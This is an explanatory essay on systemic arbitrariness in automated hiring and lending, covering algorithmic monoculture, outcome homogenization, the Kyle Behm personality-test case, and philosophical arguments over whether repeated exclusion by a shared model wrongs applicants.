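# Systemic arbitrariness: when one AI model's mistakes about a person are repeated by everyone who uses it

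## How one employer's quirk becomes a barrier everywhere

Systemic arbitrariness occurs when many organisations judge people with the same computer model, so that a mistake the model makes about one person recurs wherever that person applies. Most of the writing on it concerns hiring and lending, where software now does much of the first sorting of applicants. Philosophers distinguish several senses of "arbitrary". In the sense that matters most to this debate, a decision is arbitrary when the decider has no reason for it that serves her own purpose. For example, a lender who wants profit might turn away a borrower over something unrelated to profit.

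Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, imagine a hiring manager who interviews only candidates wearing purple shoelaces. A good applicant in brown laces loses that job but can apply to other firms, whose managers have different quirks. If one automated system replaced a thousand such managers, it might well make fewer mistakes than they did. But it would apply the same quirks at every firm, so an applicant rejected because of them at one firm would be rejected at the others too.

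### From an application to a rejection

A screening model turns what an employer or lender knows about an applicant into a number. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines records from 2018 to 2022 from pymetrics, a hiring-software company. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games, from which the company measured traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 people already doing the job, who served as examples of success, from random profiles in its database. The model then gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1. Applicants who scored above 0.5 were labeled "recommend" and those below it "do not recommend", so an applicant at 0.49 got the same label as one at 0.05.

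The models' recommendations were formally only advice to the employer. But each position drew an average of 2,404 applications, far more than a recruiter could read, and the models did not recommend 41.8% of them. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treat "do not recommend" as a rejection, which seems right for hiring at that volume.

A wrongful rejection here means the rejection of a qualified person. Every screening method produces some. Often the application lacks the information that would have shown the person was qualified. In other cases the model has "overfitted", meaning that it has learned a coincidence in its training data and applies it as a rule. Creel and Hellman suppose that the few Williams College graduates in some data set all happened to be terrible employees; a model trained on that data could reject every Williams graduate. They also cite a real system for diagnosing pneumonia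 from lung scans, which failed outside the hospital where it was trained. It had learned to spot scans from the ambulance's portable machine, which stamped the word PORTABLE on its images, because patients with pneumonia were more likely to have come by ambulance.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Picking on the Same Person* that people disagree far more about who is qualified for a job than about whether a photograph contains a dog or a cat. They also note that some people deserve rejection everywhere, such as a would-be lawyer who has not passed the bar exam. Any count of wrongful rejections therefore depends on a prior judgement about who should have been accepted.

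### How deciders come to share a model

A shared model is one model, or several built from the same components, that many separate decision-makers rely on. Companies usually come to share a model by using the same vendor, because few have the skill to build a screening system themselves.

Firms that build their own models can still end up with similar ones if they train on the same data. Good data is expensive to collect and label, and the law may restrict what an employer or lender can use, so rivals rely on the same few sources. Creel and Hellman give an example from medicine, where developers of clinical models drew their patients disproportionately from California, Massachusetts and New York. Hospitals in the other 47 states then get models shaped by the peculiarities of those patients, whichever developer they buy from.

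The third route is a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which many products are built. Two résumé screeners with different names and makers may run on the same language model.

Decision-makers who share components, such as training data or a foundation model, do not always make the same mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) call the claim that sharing components makes them fail the same people more often the "component-sharing hypothesis". In the experiments, sharing training data reliably had that effect. Sharing a foundation model had it only some of the time, depending largely on how developers had adapted the model to its task.

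### Ten employers and a million applicants

Suppose a million qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and every employer wrongly rejects one in ten of them. Each employer then makes 100,000 wrongful rejections, and the ten together make a million.

If the employers' errors are independent, meaning that rejection by one doesn't change the chance of rejection by the next, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. Among a million applicants, there is about one chance in 10,000 that anyone is rejected by all ten. About nine of the million would be rejected by seven or more employers, but they would still have somewhere to work.

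If all ten employers use one model, and the model receives the same application each time, the 100,000 people rejected by the first employer will also be rejected by the other nine.

| | Ten independent judgements | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Applicants with no wrongful rejection | about 349,000 | 900,000 |
| Applicants rejected by one to nine employers | about 651,000 | 0 |
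| Applicants rejected by all ten | almost certainly 0 | 100,000 |

No employer has become less accurate, and most applicants have an easier time under the shared model because 900,000 of them are never wrongly rejected. The remaining tenth receive all the wrongful rejections.

Partial sharing does much less harm than one might guess. If five of the employers share a model and the other five judge independently, an applicant in effect faces six separate decisions, and about one person in the million is rejected everywhere. If nine share a model and one judges independently, 10,000 people are rejected everywhere, because the independent employer accepts nine in ten of the people whom the shared model rejects. The number is also 10,000 if two rival vendors serve five employers each and the vendors' errors are independent of each other.

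Multiplying the separate rejection rates together gives the independence baseline, which is how often a person would be rejected by every decider if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) use it to measure outcome homogenization, where the same person gets the same result from different deciders more often than separate judgements would produce. They divide the observed rate of rejection by every decider by the baseline. A result of 1 means this happens as often as independence predicts, and anything higher means homogenization. The shared model in the example scores a billion. Inaccurate deciders will all reject the same person more often even when their errors are unrelated, so dividing by the baseline is meant to separate generally bad judgement from a tendency to fail the same person.

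The 100,000 face systemic exclusion, which means that all or nearly all of the decision-makers in an important area of life turn them away. Researchers who work with hiring records can see only the applications a person made, so they measure something narrower called "systemic rejection", which is rejection from every position the person applied to.

Neither column of the table describes a real labour market. Human managers never judged applicants independently, since firms often want similar people and managers often share the same prejudices, but their judgments did differ. Bommasani and colleagues cite research by Kline and others in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant who met bias at one firm had a fair chance of avoiding it at another.

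The example also assumes that the number of jobs is unlimited, so each employer hires everyone who clears its cut-off. If jobs are limited, some people must go without one whichever models the employers use. One of the main replies to the argument relies on this point.

### Kyle Behm

The best-known real case comes from *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a 2016 book by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. Kyle Behm, a college student, had taken a year and a half away from his studies to get treatment for bipolar disorder, according to the LitCharts study guide to the book. In 2012 he applied for a job at a Kroger supermarket, where a friend had offered to vouch for him. He heard nothing, and the friend later told him that the application's personality test had "red-lighted" him.

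The test came from Kronos, a company that licensed hiring software to many large stores. In the 99% Invisible podcast episode *The Age of the Algorithm*, O'Neil recounts how Behm described the questions to his father, a lawyer. Some resembled questions from a mental health assessment Behm had taken in hospital, which graded patients on traits such as neuroticism and conscientiousness. That raised a legal problem, because the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers to make a health exam part of hiring.

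*Personality Tests Are Failing American Workers*, O'Neil's 2018 column for Bloomberg View, reports that Behm's father got him to apply to six more companies that used the same test, and Behm failed it every time. His father then filed complaints against all seven companies, some of them jointly with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. One of the seven, the retailer Lowe's, announced on 5 December 2017 that it had changed its online screening to give people with mental health disabilities a better chance of consideration. It made the announcement in partnership with the Bazelon Center, which campaigns for people with such disabilities.

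O'Neil concludes from cases like this that scale turns harmful models "from local nuisances into tsunami forces", a line from the book that *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) quotes. Tests of this kind were widespread in the 2010s. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Are Workplace Personality Tests Fair?*, 60% to 70% of prospective US workers faced online tests of personality, skills or other traits, up from 30% to 40% about five years before.

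The case is weak evidence of how often people are shut out in this way. Behm learned why he had failed only because he had a friend inside the first firm, and most rejected applicants never hear back. It is also an awkward example of arbitrariness, because his father complained that the test screened out people with a mental illness, which would be objectionable even at a single employer. The harder case is that of a Williams graduate whom every employer rejects because of an accident in the training data, and who has no disability law to invoke.

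### Monoculture, and how close hiring is to one

The right-hand column of the table shows what is usually called algorithmic monoculture, in which many deciders in one field rely on the same or similar models. As Kleinberg and Raghavan explain in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the term comes from farming, where a farmer who plants a single crop can lose all of it to a single disease. Writers on computer security adopted the comparison, and the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale later applied it to credit, arguing that lenders' methods of assessing borrowers had converged and then failed together when the economy worsened. Kleinberg and Raghavan use the term only for deciders who use the same algorithm, while Bommasani and colleagues (2022) extended it to systems that only share components. The opposite, in which different deciders use different models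 or methods, is called polyculture.

The farming comparison fits hiring only loosely. Farmers worry about a shock that ruins the whole crop at once, but a shared hiring model can leave an applicant "locked out of the market", in Kleinberg and Raghavan's phrase, even when it works as well as it always has.

It is hard to tell how close hiring has come to a monoculture, partly because many of the figures come from companies with something to sell. The clearest trend is in the use of HireVue, a company that sells automated candidate screening. Creel and Hellman report that over a third of the Fortune 100, the hundred largest US companies by revenue, used it in 2021. According to the 2026 study by Bommasani and colleagues, that share had passed 60% by May 2023, when eight of the ten largest US federal agencies also used it.

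Newer figures measure something broader. Workday (2026) reports that more than 65% of the Fortune 500 use at least one of its products, which include financial software. Jobscan's *Applicant Tracking System (ATS) Usage Report* (2026) detected applicant tracking software, which handles applications as they move through recruitment, at 97.4% of the Fortune 500. That market is not especially concentrated. Apps Run The World's *Worldwide Applicant Tracking Systems Software Market Forecast 2024-2029, $M* gives the ten biggest vendors 51.1% of worldwide sales in 2024 and the biggest, iCIMS, 10.7%. The recruiting company Pin (2026) found 23 different systems among the more than 600 teams connected to its own product, none used by more than one in six teams, though its customers may not be typical.

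Sharing tracking software is a poor indicator of sharing a scoring model. Two firms can use the same tracking system and score applicants differently, or not score them at all, while two firms on different systems can use the same scoring model. Firms that share a vendor may also use different models. Employers who bought from pymetrics generally got models trained on their own staff, although 42 of the company's models screened applicants at more than one firm. For people applying to those positions, rejection at one firm meant rejection at any other firm using the same model. Pymetrics also reused an applicant's game results for any further pymetrics application within 330 days. The ten-employer example depends on the share of openings in a field that a single model screens, which none of the market figures measure.

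Writers who agree on how shared models work disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with them. Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary rejection by one employer ordinarily wrongs nobody, but that it becomes a wrong when the same person is rejected across a whole area of opportunity. Others think that anyone who decides for millions must, because of that scale, offer a general justification, meaning a rule that covers all relevantly similar cases. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that shared models shut more people out, because if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of candidates go without work whether employers share one model or use many.

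## The view that the wrong lies in repeated exclusion, not in arbitrariness

Creel and Hellman, a philosopher and a professor of law, think the problem with automated hiring is that rejections are repeated. Someone who agrees will try to stop one model's judgement from reaching every employer. People who complain about automated hiring tend to blame the silliness of particular rejections instead, and someone who takes that view will try to make the model more sensible.

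The argument concerns fields where nobody has laid down the criteria for a decision, with hiring and lending as the main examples.

### What "arbitrary" could mean

A rejected applicant who calls a decision arbitrary might mean that she could not have predicted it. People have good reason to want predictable employers, since they choose courses and careers with jobs in mind, but wanting predictability does not give them a right to it. The strongest case for such a right is that of an applicant who spends time applying because she has the qualifications listed in the advertisement. Creel and Hellman are unsure whether even she has this right. They imagine an employer who interviews three candidates who all have strong advertised qualifications, realises that she had misunderstood what the job requires, and hires someone quite different. The employer does not seem to have wronged the three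 candidates. If she did, it is because she invited them to rely on the advertisement, and most unpredictable decisions involve no such invitation.

The applicant might mean instead that no rule governed the decision. That complaint hardly fits software, since an algorithm is a set of rules and a fixed model gives the same answer whenever it receives the same application. A more promising complaint is that nobody can understand the rule. But an employer who announces that he will hire whomever he wants may also follow a pattern that neither he nor the applicants could put into words, and it is not clear that he wrongs anyone by choosing that way.

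An obvious objection is that the law sometimes requires an explanation, as when the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act obliges lenders to explain why they refuse a loan. Creel and Hellman answer that this duty serves other purposes. It discourages lenders from relying on race or sex, shows borrowers what they could change, and lets them correct errors, such as a record of a bankruptcy that never happened. This answer is slightly incomplete, because an explanation can serve these purposes only if it reflects the rule the lender used, and a rule that nobody understands is hard to explain faithfully. Still, the borrower's complaint is then about discrimination, planning or accuracy, and calling the decision arbitrary adds nothing to it.

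An arbitrary decision is most naturally understood as an unreasonable one, but whose interests must a good reason serve? A bank might refuse a mortgage because many such loans would endanger the housing market, because the borrower would probably default and ruin her credit, or because the bank would not make a profit. If the reason had to serve the public or the borrower, the bank would need a duty to act on their behalf. It may have one, but then a bank that ignored the public interest would do wrong by breaching that duty, whether or not its decision was also arbitrary. Creel and Hellman therefore settle on reasons that serve the decision-maker's own interests.

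One mistake does not make a decision arbitrary in this sense. Every screening method rejects some good borrowers, so a good borrower who is rejected would have to show that another method would have served the lender better across all its applicants. The lender must also go by the evidence it has, so if careful tests suggest that a model will find reliable borrowers, it makes sense to use the model even if it later performs badly. Under the final version of the definition, a decision is arbitrary if it comes from a method ill-suited to the decider's own aims, judged by the evidence available to the decider.

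An employer can have a reason for choosing applicants by lottery, namely that it seems the fairest way to share out jobs. Some people would still feel slighted if an employer drew names from a hat, because they think a rejection should have some reason behind it. Lotteries matter here because the remedy Creel and Hellman eventually recommend involves random choice.

### Why an inefficient employer wrongs nobody

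The complaint sounds odd when spelled out. The borrower is telling the lender that it had a duty to her to "do what seems reasonably likely to be good for you", meaning good for the lender. A shopkeeper who stocks the wrong goods and loses money has been foolish, and his customers may be annoyed, but he has not wronged them. Employers should consider how their decisions affect applicants, and sometimes the applicants' interests should come first, but that does not mean employers owe it to applicants to serve the employers' own interests well.

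There are exceptions. An employer who promised to use certain criteria, or encouraged people to prepare for them, may wrong applicants by using others. Someone who earned a degree because employers in her field required it might have a similar claim. In criminal justice, the accused have so much at stake that the authorities owe them accuracy. Creel and Hellman attribute the wrong in these cases to the broken promise, the misplaced reliance or the failure of accuracy.

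Some reasons are also bad in themselves. An employer who rejects a qualified applicant because of her race wrongs her, but the decision need not be arbitrary or irrational, since race and sex sometimes correlate with traits that employers care about. This is the best evidence that irrationality and wrongness are separate. The manager who likes purple shoelaces is irrational but, on this view, harmless. A ban on irrational decisions could still help catch discrimination. US courts have reviewed government decisions partly to "smoke out" illegitimate motives, though Creel and Hellman take no position on whether the same approach would work for algorithms.

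### Treating like cases alike

A borrower could accept that a lender is free to make foolish decisions and still insist that it treat similar applicants alike. If her neighbour has the same finances and got a loan, she should get one too. This principle does not require accuracy, and it implies that a model that wrongly rejects one applicant should also wrongly reject everyone relevantly like her.

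On one reading, the principle of treating like cases alike tells lenders to apply their rule consistently, which software does. On the other, the rule itself must group similar people together. Creel and Hellman challenge this second reading with a criticism that Peter Westen published in 1982. Westen argued that people are alike or unalike only for some purpose. A tall man and a short woman who are equally good at making widgets are alike for a widget factory's purposes but not for those of a men's basketball coach. Suppose the factory's model picks the woman over the man. It has treated like cases differently for the factory's purposes, but that only means it assesses widget-making ability poorly. The man's complaint is again that the factory does not serve its own ends, and he has no more claim than before to have it do so.

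Westen's article set off a vigorous exchange among legal scholars. The step most open to challenge is letting the decider's purpose settle who is alike. One could think that two people with equal need, or who have worked equally hard, are alike in a way that matters whatever the factory wants. Creel and Hellman could reply that this implies a duty to reward need or effort, and that a factory which ignores need or effort does wrong by breaching that duty. They make the same argument about reasons that serve the public. The argument is powerful, perhaps too much so, because whenever someone names a reason the employer should have respected, they can say the wrong is the failure to respect that reason. Hardly any complaint would then be about arbitrariness itself.

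The principle is in any case a poor weapon against shared models, which treat identical applications alike far more reliably than separate managers do.

### How an accident becomes a rule

The quirks of a shared model come largely from overfitting, which means learning coincidences in the training data. A well-known example is an image classifier that its makers deliberately trained to be bad. It tells wolves from dogs by whether the picture contains snow, because photos of wolves often do. It does well on pictures like those it was trained on, but it would fail on a wolf in a vet's clinic.

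Relying on snow is an obvious mistake, but the accidental patterns in job applications may be much harder to find. Creel and Hellman cite research by Ilyas and others suggesting that some features are highly predictive in the training data yet fragile and incomprehensible to people. An invented example is a combination of purple shoelaces, a square forehead and a habit of scratching one's right ear. An applicant who lost a job over something like that could never guess the reason. Other features, which the researcher Gabriel Goh calls "contaminated", mix something relevant to the job with an accident of the data. An employer who removed such a feature would lose the relevant part as well.

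Different models can pick up the same accidental patterns from shared data. The clearest evidence comes from the image-recognition competition run by the maintainers of ImageNet, a database of 14 million labeled photographs. Many of the winning models share weaknesses, including a heavy reliance on background texture. Such models have confidently labeled a squirrel on a wet stone as a sea lion and a dragonfly on a cross-hatched lawn chair as a manhole cover. Creel and Hellman expect the problem to be worse in fields such as hiring, where good data is scarcer.

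Overfitting fits Creel and Hellman's definition of arbitrariness less well than they suggest. They call a rule against Williams graduates arbitrary because it does not serve the employer's interests, but they held earlier that arbitrariness depends on the evidence for the whole method. An employer who tested an overfitted model carefully, found it better than the alternatives and adopted it would not be acting arbitrarily, even if the model rejected every Williams graduate who applied. Strictly, the definition covers only employers who should have known that their method was poor. This barely weakens their main argument, because they object to systemic exclusion whether or not the model behind it is arbitrary.

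### Why exclusion needs a justification

Creel and Hellman call a system that judges people uniformly across much of a sector an "algorithmic leviathan". If such a system excluded a racial minority, it would be objectionable as discrimination. The new concern is for people who have nothing in common except that the model misjudges them. Even if employers equalised acceptance or error rates across every legally protected group, the same individuals could still be rejected every time.

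Some experimental evidence supports this. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) trained models on US census survey data to predict who was employed, who had health insurance and how people's incomes compared with the poverty line. The models tended to fail the same individuals, but there was little sign of this when the researchers compared racial groups. Checking accuracy would not have revealed the pattern either, since in another of their experiments sharing training data left the error rates almost unchanged.

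Kearns and others give computer scientists a reason to resist caring about individuals in this way. They point out that any imperfect model treats at least one group badly, the people it gets wrong, so a demand for fairness to every possible group cannot be met. Creel and Hellman accept this for a single decision, but they object to misjudging the same person again and again, even if it happens to only one person. They call such a person an "algorithmic Job", after the biblical figure who could not explain his sufferings.

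Exclusion is more serious when more of the sector is closed to the person and when the sector is more important. It is worse still if one model affects several areas of life. Fourcade and Healy have described credit scores this way, since a bad score can count against someone in hiring and insurance as well as lending.

The argument about justification is modelled on US discrimination law. If a hiring test screens out a disproportionate number of people from a protected group, the employer can sometimes defend it as a business necessity, but not if the test fails to serve the employer's own aims. Creel and Hellman think that shutting an individual out of a whole sector similarly needs a defence. Employers who use an arbitrary model have no defence. If the model is rational, they can say that it helps them choose good staff, but that may be too weak a reason for closing off most of someone's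 working life. Arbitrariness therefore matters only indirectly, by removing a defence that might not have been sufficient anyway.

If this view is right, removing a model's arbitrary features would leave much of the problem in place. Removing them would also be very hard, because anyone who could identify the people a model misjudges would already have built that knowledge into the model. Creel and Hellman regard asking a human to check a random sample of the results as just a way of adding a second method of judging. They would like governments to stop any one company's algorithms from dominating a sector. Because rival companies may train on the same data, they also recommend choosing at random among several good models for each decision. People who cannot prove why a model keeps rejecting them would benefit as much as anyone else.

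### The missing argument

Creel and Hellman's case rests on the claim that exclusion from a sector is a serious moral matter. They write, "We will not argue for this assertion here", because a proper defence would take an article or a book, but they list theories on which such exclusion is likely to be objectionable. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum hold that people need to develop an adequate range of capacities. Joseph Raz holds that an autonomous life requires enough worthwhile options. John Rawls asks institutions to attend to the least well-off, and Elizabeth Anderson objects to social hierarchies of esteem or domination.

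The list is reasonable, but what counts as wrong differs slightly between the theories. A Williams graduate whom every bank refuses may have family money and so not be among the least well-off. Someone whom a model shuts out of accountancy may still have plenty of other worthwhile options.

Bommasani and colleagues (2022), with Creel among the authors, supplied part of the missing argument. They follow Anderson, who holds that people in a just society must be able to relate as equals. Firms in one sector will often agree about who the best candidates are, and there is nothing wrong with that, but the same ranking should not dominate a sector so thoroughly that some people cannot work in it at all. People without access to jobs, education or credit lose standing with others, which makes it harder for them to take part in democratic life as equals. Bommasani and colleagues also take the idea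 of a threshold from Raz. If autonomy means having a sufficient range of varied opportunities, losing one job does not harm it, but losing all of them does. They add that losing most of them may be enough in some settings.

Anderson's theory applies best when the excluded people form a recognisable lower rank. A few thousand strangers whom the same software happens to score badly do not look like a group. They may lose esteem because they are out of work, but so may anyone else who is unemployed, whatever the cause. Raz's threshold suits scattered individuals better, though it is hard to meet. Whether many real applicants come near it is partly a question of fact, which Bommasani and colleagues have since tested on hiring records.

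A more serious problem is that these theories all explain why it is bad to have no opportunities, but none shows that a shared model is to blame. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) concede that when there are more candidates than jobs, some people must be rejected by every employer.

### Whether the excluded could reasonably object

Creel has since worked on a fuller moral argument. In the abstract for a 2025 talk in MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar*, she asked whether it is unfair to let an algorithm's quirks consistently exclude a small number of people, and whether the unfairness depends on a link with bias. Hedden and Raghavan summarise her answers from an unpublished manuscript, in which she argues that the harm cannot be reduced to discrimination.

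The manuscript uses contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory. It holds that, roughly, an arrangement is wrong if someone who has to live under it could reasonably reject it, given the burdens the alternatives would place on other people. Creel argues that the people whom a shared model systemically excludes could reasonably reject the whole arrangement if a feasible alternative would impose little burden and would reduce systemic exclusion rather than just move it onto other people.

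In the example of the ten employers, the total number of wrongful rejections is the same with or without a shared model, so adding up harms gives no reason to prefer either. A contractualist instead compares one person's complaint with another's. If the employers judged independently, most of the people wrongly rejected would be wrongly rejected only once or twice, and each would have a much weaker complaint than someone wrongly rejected by all ten.

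This argument is better than the one in Creel and Hellman's article because it does not need a theory of exactly how bad exclusion is. But it makes the wrong conditional, since the excluded might have to put up with their position if variety were expensive or made employers much worse at hiring. These drawbacks may well be small, because equally accurate models often disagree about particular people. Variety must also reduce exclusion, not just move it to other people. That condition is harder to meet, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that variety meets it when the number of jobs is fixed.

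Part of the disagreement depends on what Creel means by a chance at a job. She is discussing software that decides which applications a recruiter will read, and she says an applicant has a chance if the software's score guarantees that a human will consider her. In that sense, more people can have a chance when employers use different software, even if the number of jobs stays the same. Creel leaves open whether human consideration is good in itself. If it is not, her argument is much weaker, because Kyle Behm wanted the supermarket to hire him.

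It is also unclear who has done wrong. The manuscript's question is whether people could reject the system as a whole, and Bommasani and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that no single organisation is responsible for homogenization and that one acting alone cannot always fix it. In the ten-employer example, each further employer that joins the shared model multiplies the expected number of people without any offer by ten. The last employer to adopt the model therefore does far more damage than the first, though it acts for the same reason and perhaps without knowing what the others use. It would be strange to blame that employer alone. This is a better argument for sector-wide rules than for complaints against particular firms.

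### Bottlenecks

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023), which Creel also co-wrote, reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of equal opportunity. It builds on the work of the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, who discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams. In Williams's imaginary society, warriors get all the wealth and respect, and a contest at the age of sixteen decides who becomes one. Warriors' children win more often because they eat better and train more. Suppose the society removes that advantage by raising every child in the same academy from birth. Fishkin thinks something is still wrong, because a child who would make an excellent scribe but cannot throw a javelin has no route to a good life. The contest may also exclude children who would fight well but whose skills it does not measure.

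Fishkin calls such a decision point a bottleneck and assesses its severity and its legitimacy. Severity depends on how many people and opportunities the bottleneck affects and how strictly it controls them, from a weak preference to an absolute bar. Legitimacy is how well its use can be justified. Jain and colleagues divide legitimacy into accuracy and a social part, whether it is right to use this kind of prediction for this purpose at all. A manager who insists on purple shoelaces is an illegitimate but mild bottleneck, while a model that most of a sector uses to reject people outright is a severe one, however accurate it is.

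Severity takes priority on this account, so a severe bottleneck can call for action even if it is legitimate. Suppose every firm's software rejects people with gaps in their employment. Each firm may see nothing to worry about, yet all of them would reject someone who stopped work because of illness or to look after a child.

Jain and colleagues also hold that people subject to an illegitimate algorithm have a right to demand that it become legitimate or stop affecting their lives, and they count accuracy as part of legitimacy. This seems to give applicants a claim against a single employer with an inaccurate model, which Creel and Hellman deny. Creel and Hellman's view is more plausible for private employers, because otherwise a corner shop that hires on a bad hunch would owe its applicants a better method.

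The bottleneck theory is most useful for showing what kind of variety matters. Deciders can differ in the components of their models, in their criteria, in their procedures or simply in being separate organisations. Jain and colleagues value this variety only as a means to what they call pluralism of opportunity, in which many different kinds of people have several chances at things they value. They imagine a rich society in which a single algorithm gives a good life to 99% of people and excludes a different 1% each year. This society has pluralism of opportunity even though it has only one decider with one criterion. That result depends mainly on the excluded group changing each year, since an algorithm that always excluded the same 1% would produce the lifelong exclusion that Creel and Hellman fear. Ten different models that all favour the same people would not provide pluralism of opportunity.

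The theory does not specify how severe is too severe, and Jain and colleagues say that regulators may first need ways to measure severity. The theory also shows that an algorithm can do little about scarcity. The army in the warrior society has a fixed number of places, so changing the test would change which children miss out but not how many. Fishkin himself goes further and calls for more kinds of valued work, with less competition for each.

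### Public bodies

The claim that inefficiency wrongs nobody depends on the decider being free to neglect its own aims. A shopkeeper is free to run his shop badly, but a benefits office has no aims of its own in that sense. Legislators set its purpose and the conditions for payment, and a person who meets those conditions is entitled to the money. If the office refuses her because it relies on a poor model, she has a complaint the first time it happens.

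Creel and Hellman can accommodate this case. They limit their argument to fields without set criteria, and they already make an exception for criminal justice. They could say that the office wrongs the claimant by withholding what it owes her, whether or not the decision was arbitrary. But the same answer would apply to much of what governments decide about individuals, including tax, benefits and asylum. Public bodies also commonly owe people reasons for their decisions, a duty that other writers extend to private companies whose decisions affect millions of people. Creel and Hellman expect their argument about isolated arbitrary decisions to generalise beyond hiring and lending, but for the state, at least, most decisions about individuals would be exceptions.

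A different problem for the objection to repetition is that there is often only one public body to apply to. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) points out that discouraging a monopoly is impractical where a country deliberately has a single decider, as it does for immigration. Bommasani and colleagues' (2022) measure of homogenization doesn't help either, because it always equals 1 when there is one decider. But repetition can still happen over time. If an immigration service replaces hundreds of officers with one model, someone who reapplies may be rejected because of the same quirk as before, whereas previously a different officer might have handled her case.

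Using several models is a less attractive remedy here than in hiring. If the service chose among them at random, two refugees with the same claim could get different answers. Job applicants can accept some luck, since usually none of them is entitled to the job. But a refugee who meets the legal test is entitled to protection, and after a wrong refusal she needs an explanation she can challenge and an appeal that can correct the mistake.

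## The view that whoever decides for millions owes more general reasons

Some writers think a private company that judges millions of people has enough power over them to owe them reasons for its decisions, as governments commonly do. On the view described here, the company also owes a more demanding kind of reason than a single recruiter would, namely a general justification that covers all relevantly similar cases. People who hold this view will want the makers and users of a shared model to defend it better. Creel and Hellman, who deny that private employers have any general duty to avoid arbitrary decisions, would rather see more variety in how decisions are made.

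### Two ways to defend a rejection

Suppose an accountancy firm turns down a woman who has not worked for three years. The recruiter might explain that tax law has changed a lot since the applicant last worked, that her references were vague, and that the job has little supervision. These reasons concern this applicant and this job. The recruiter does not claim that a three-year gap should always count against someone, and may have hired a man with a longer gap last spring because he had spent it teaching tax law.

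The firm could instead say that it rejects anyone who has been out of practice for more than two years, because tax law changes every year and retraining is expensive. This reason covers people the firm has never met. An applicant can work out beforehand whether the rule applies to her, and a critic can look for cases where it gives a bad result, such as that of the man who taught tax law.

Moral philosophers disagree about whether a justification like the recruiter's can be complete without a principle behind it. Particularists, the best known of whom is Jonathan Dancy, think it can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the most prominent argument for particularism is that the same feature can be a reason for an action in one case, a reason against it in another and no reason at all in a third. In one of Dancy's examples,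 a candidate's great eagerness for a job is sometimes a reason to appoint her and sometimes a reason not to. If reasons work like this, a good judge needs to look closely at each case, and a list of principles may only get in the way.

Brad Hooker, a critic of Dancy, thinks the example proves little. An applicant's eagerness may be evidence that she will be happy in the job and work hard, or that she is such a bad employee that nobody else will hire her. Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism*, argues that the underlying reason, finding the person who will do the job best, is the same in both cases. He thinks some features always count for or against an action but other features can outweigh them, so people still need judgement. Asking an employer for general reasons therefore doesn't mean asking for rules without exceptions.

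### Whether particularists can be trusted

Hooker also complains that particularists are hard to predict. He imagines a farmer who needs a neighbour's help with next month's harvest and can get it only by helping the neighbour now. Neither the courts nor the fear of a bad reputation will make the neighbour keep the bargain, so the farmer has to rely on the neighbour's moral views. One possible neighbour, Patty, is a particularist fully committed to acting morally. But she thinks any fact might cancel the force of a promise, and she can't say in advance which facts would. The other, Gerry, believes in general principles. He might also break his promise, for instance to save a relative's life, and it is unclear how great the danger would have to be. Still, he always gives a promise some weight, and only a few kinds of fact could outweigh it. Hooker concludes that the farmer should deal with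 Gerry.

Dancy replies that people can decide case by case and still behave predictably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as partly a factual question about which kind of person is easier to predict. It also points out a difficulty for Hooker's side, since people become less predictable too when their principles contain many exceptions and they use judgement to apply them.

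Applicants can't test a screening model, so as far as they can tell, almost any fact might matter, even though someone who could test a fixed model freely could predict its decisions perfectly. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, describes a test of Retorio, a product that scores job candidates on video. The same video got a much higher score when the testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A candidate could not have guessed this, just as the farmer could not guess what would release Patty from her promise.

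Hooker was writing about moral agents, and applying his complaint to software is a reconstruction. The complaint is also weaker when applied to software, because Patty has made a promise, whereas an employer has usually promised applicants nothing. The case for general reasons therefore also needs the claim that a company using a model makes rules.

### How repeated verdicts amount to a rule

The argument runs as follows:

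1. A model that repeats its verdict across millions of cases in effect lays down a rule.
2. People who are subject to a rule can ask for a reason that holds for everyone under it.
3. A reason that would do for one person's judgement of one case is therefore not enough for the model.

None of the writers discussed here states the whole argument. Legal scholars have argued that automated systems make rules. Philosophers, writing mainly about institutions that people cannot avoid, have defended versions of the claim that people can ask for reasons. The conclusion and the use of particularism to explain it are both reconstructions.

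Danielle Citron gives the legal version of this view in *Technological Due Process* (2008). American administrative law, Citron explains, has one set of procedures for deciding individual cases and another for making rules. People get notice and a chance to be heard when an agency decides their case, and the public can take part when an agency makes a rule. Both procedures depend on clear statements of reasons. Automated systems decide cases and make rules at the same time, so a person whom the software refuses may have had no hearing, and the public may have had no say in the rule. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* calls this "invisible policymaking" and suggests that some design choices should go through formal rulemaking.

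Both works are about government. Citron and Frank Pasquale later asked for similar safeguards when private companies score people, including a chance to challenge decisions based on a score.

A model's repeated verdicts can reasonably be called a rule, because an employer that adopts a model decides in advance how it will treat every later applicant. In the pymetrics system, the cut-off of 0.5 applied to applicants nobody at the company had heard of yet. A recruiter with a bad habit, by contrast, can still stop and think when an application seems unusual.

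A complicated model can let eagerness raise one applicant's score and lower another's, so a particularist might object that it is nothing like a rule. But many of Dancy's critics hold that such differences can follow a pattern that someone could write down, and a model's do, because the model is a very long formula.

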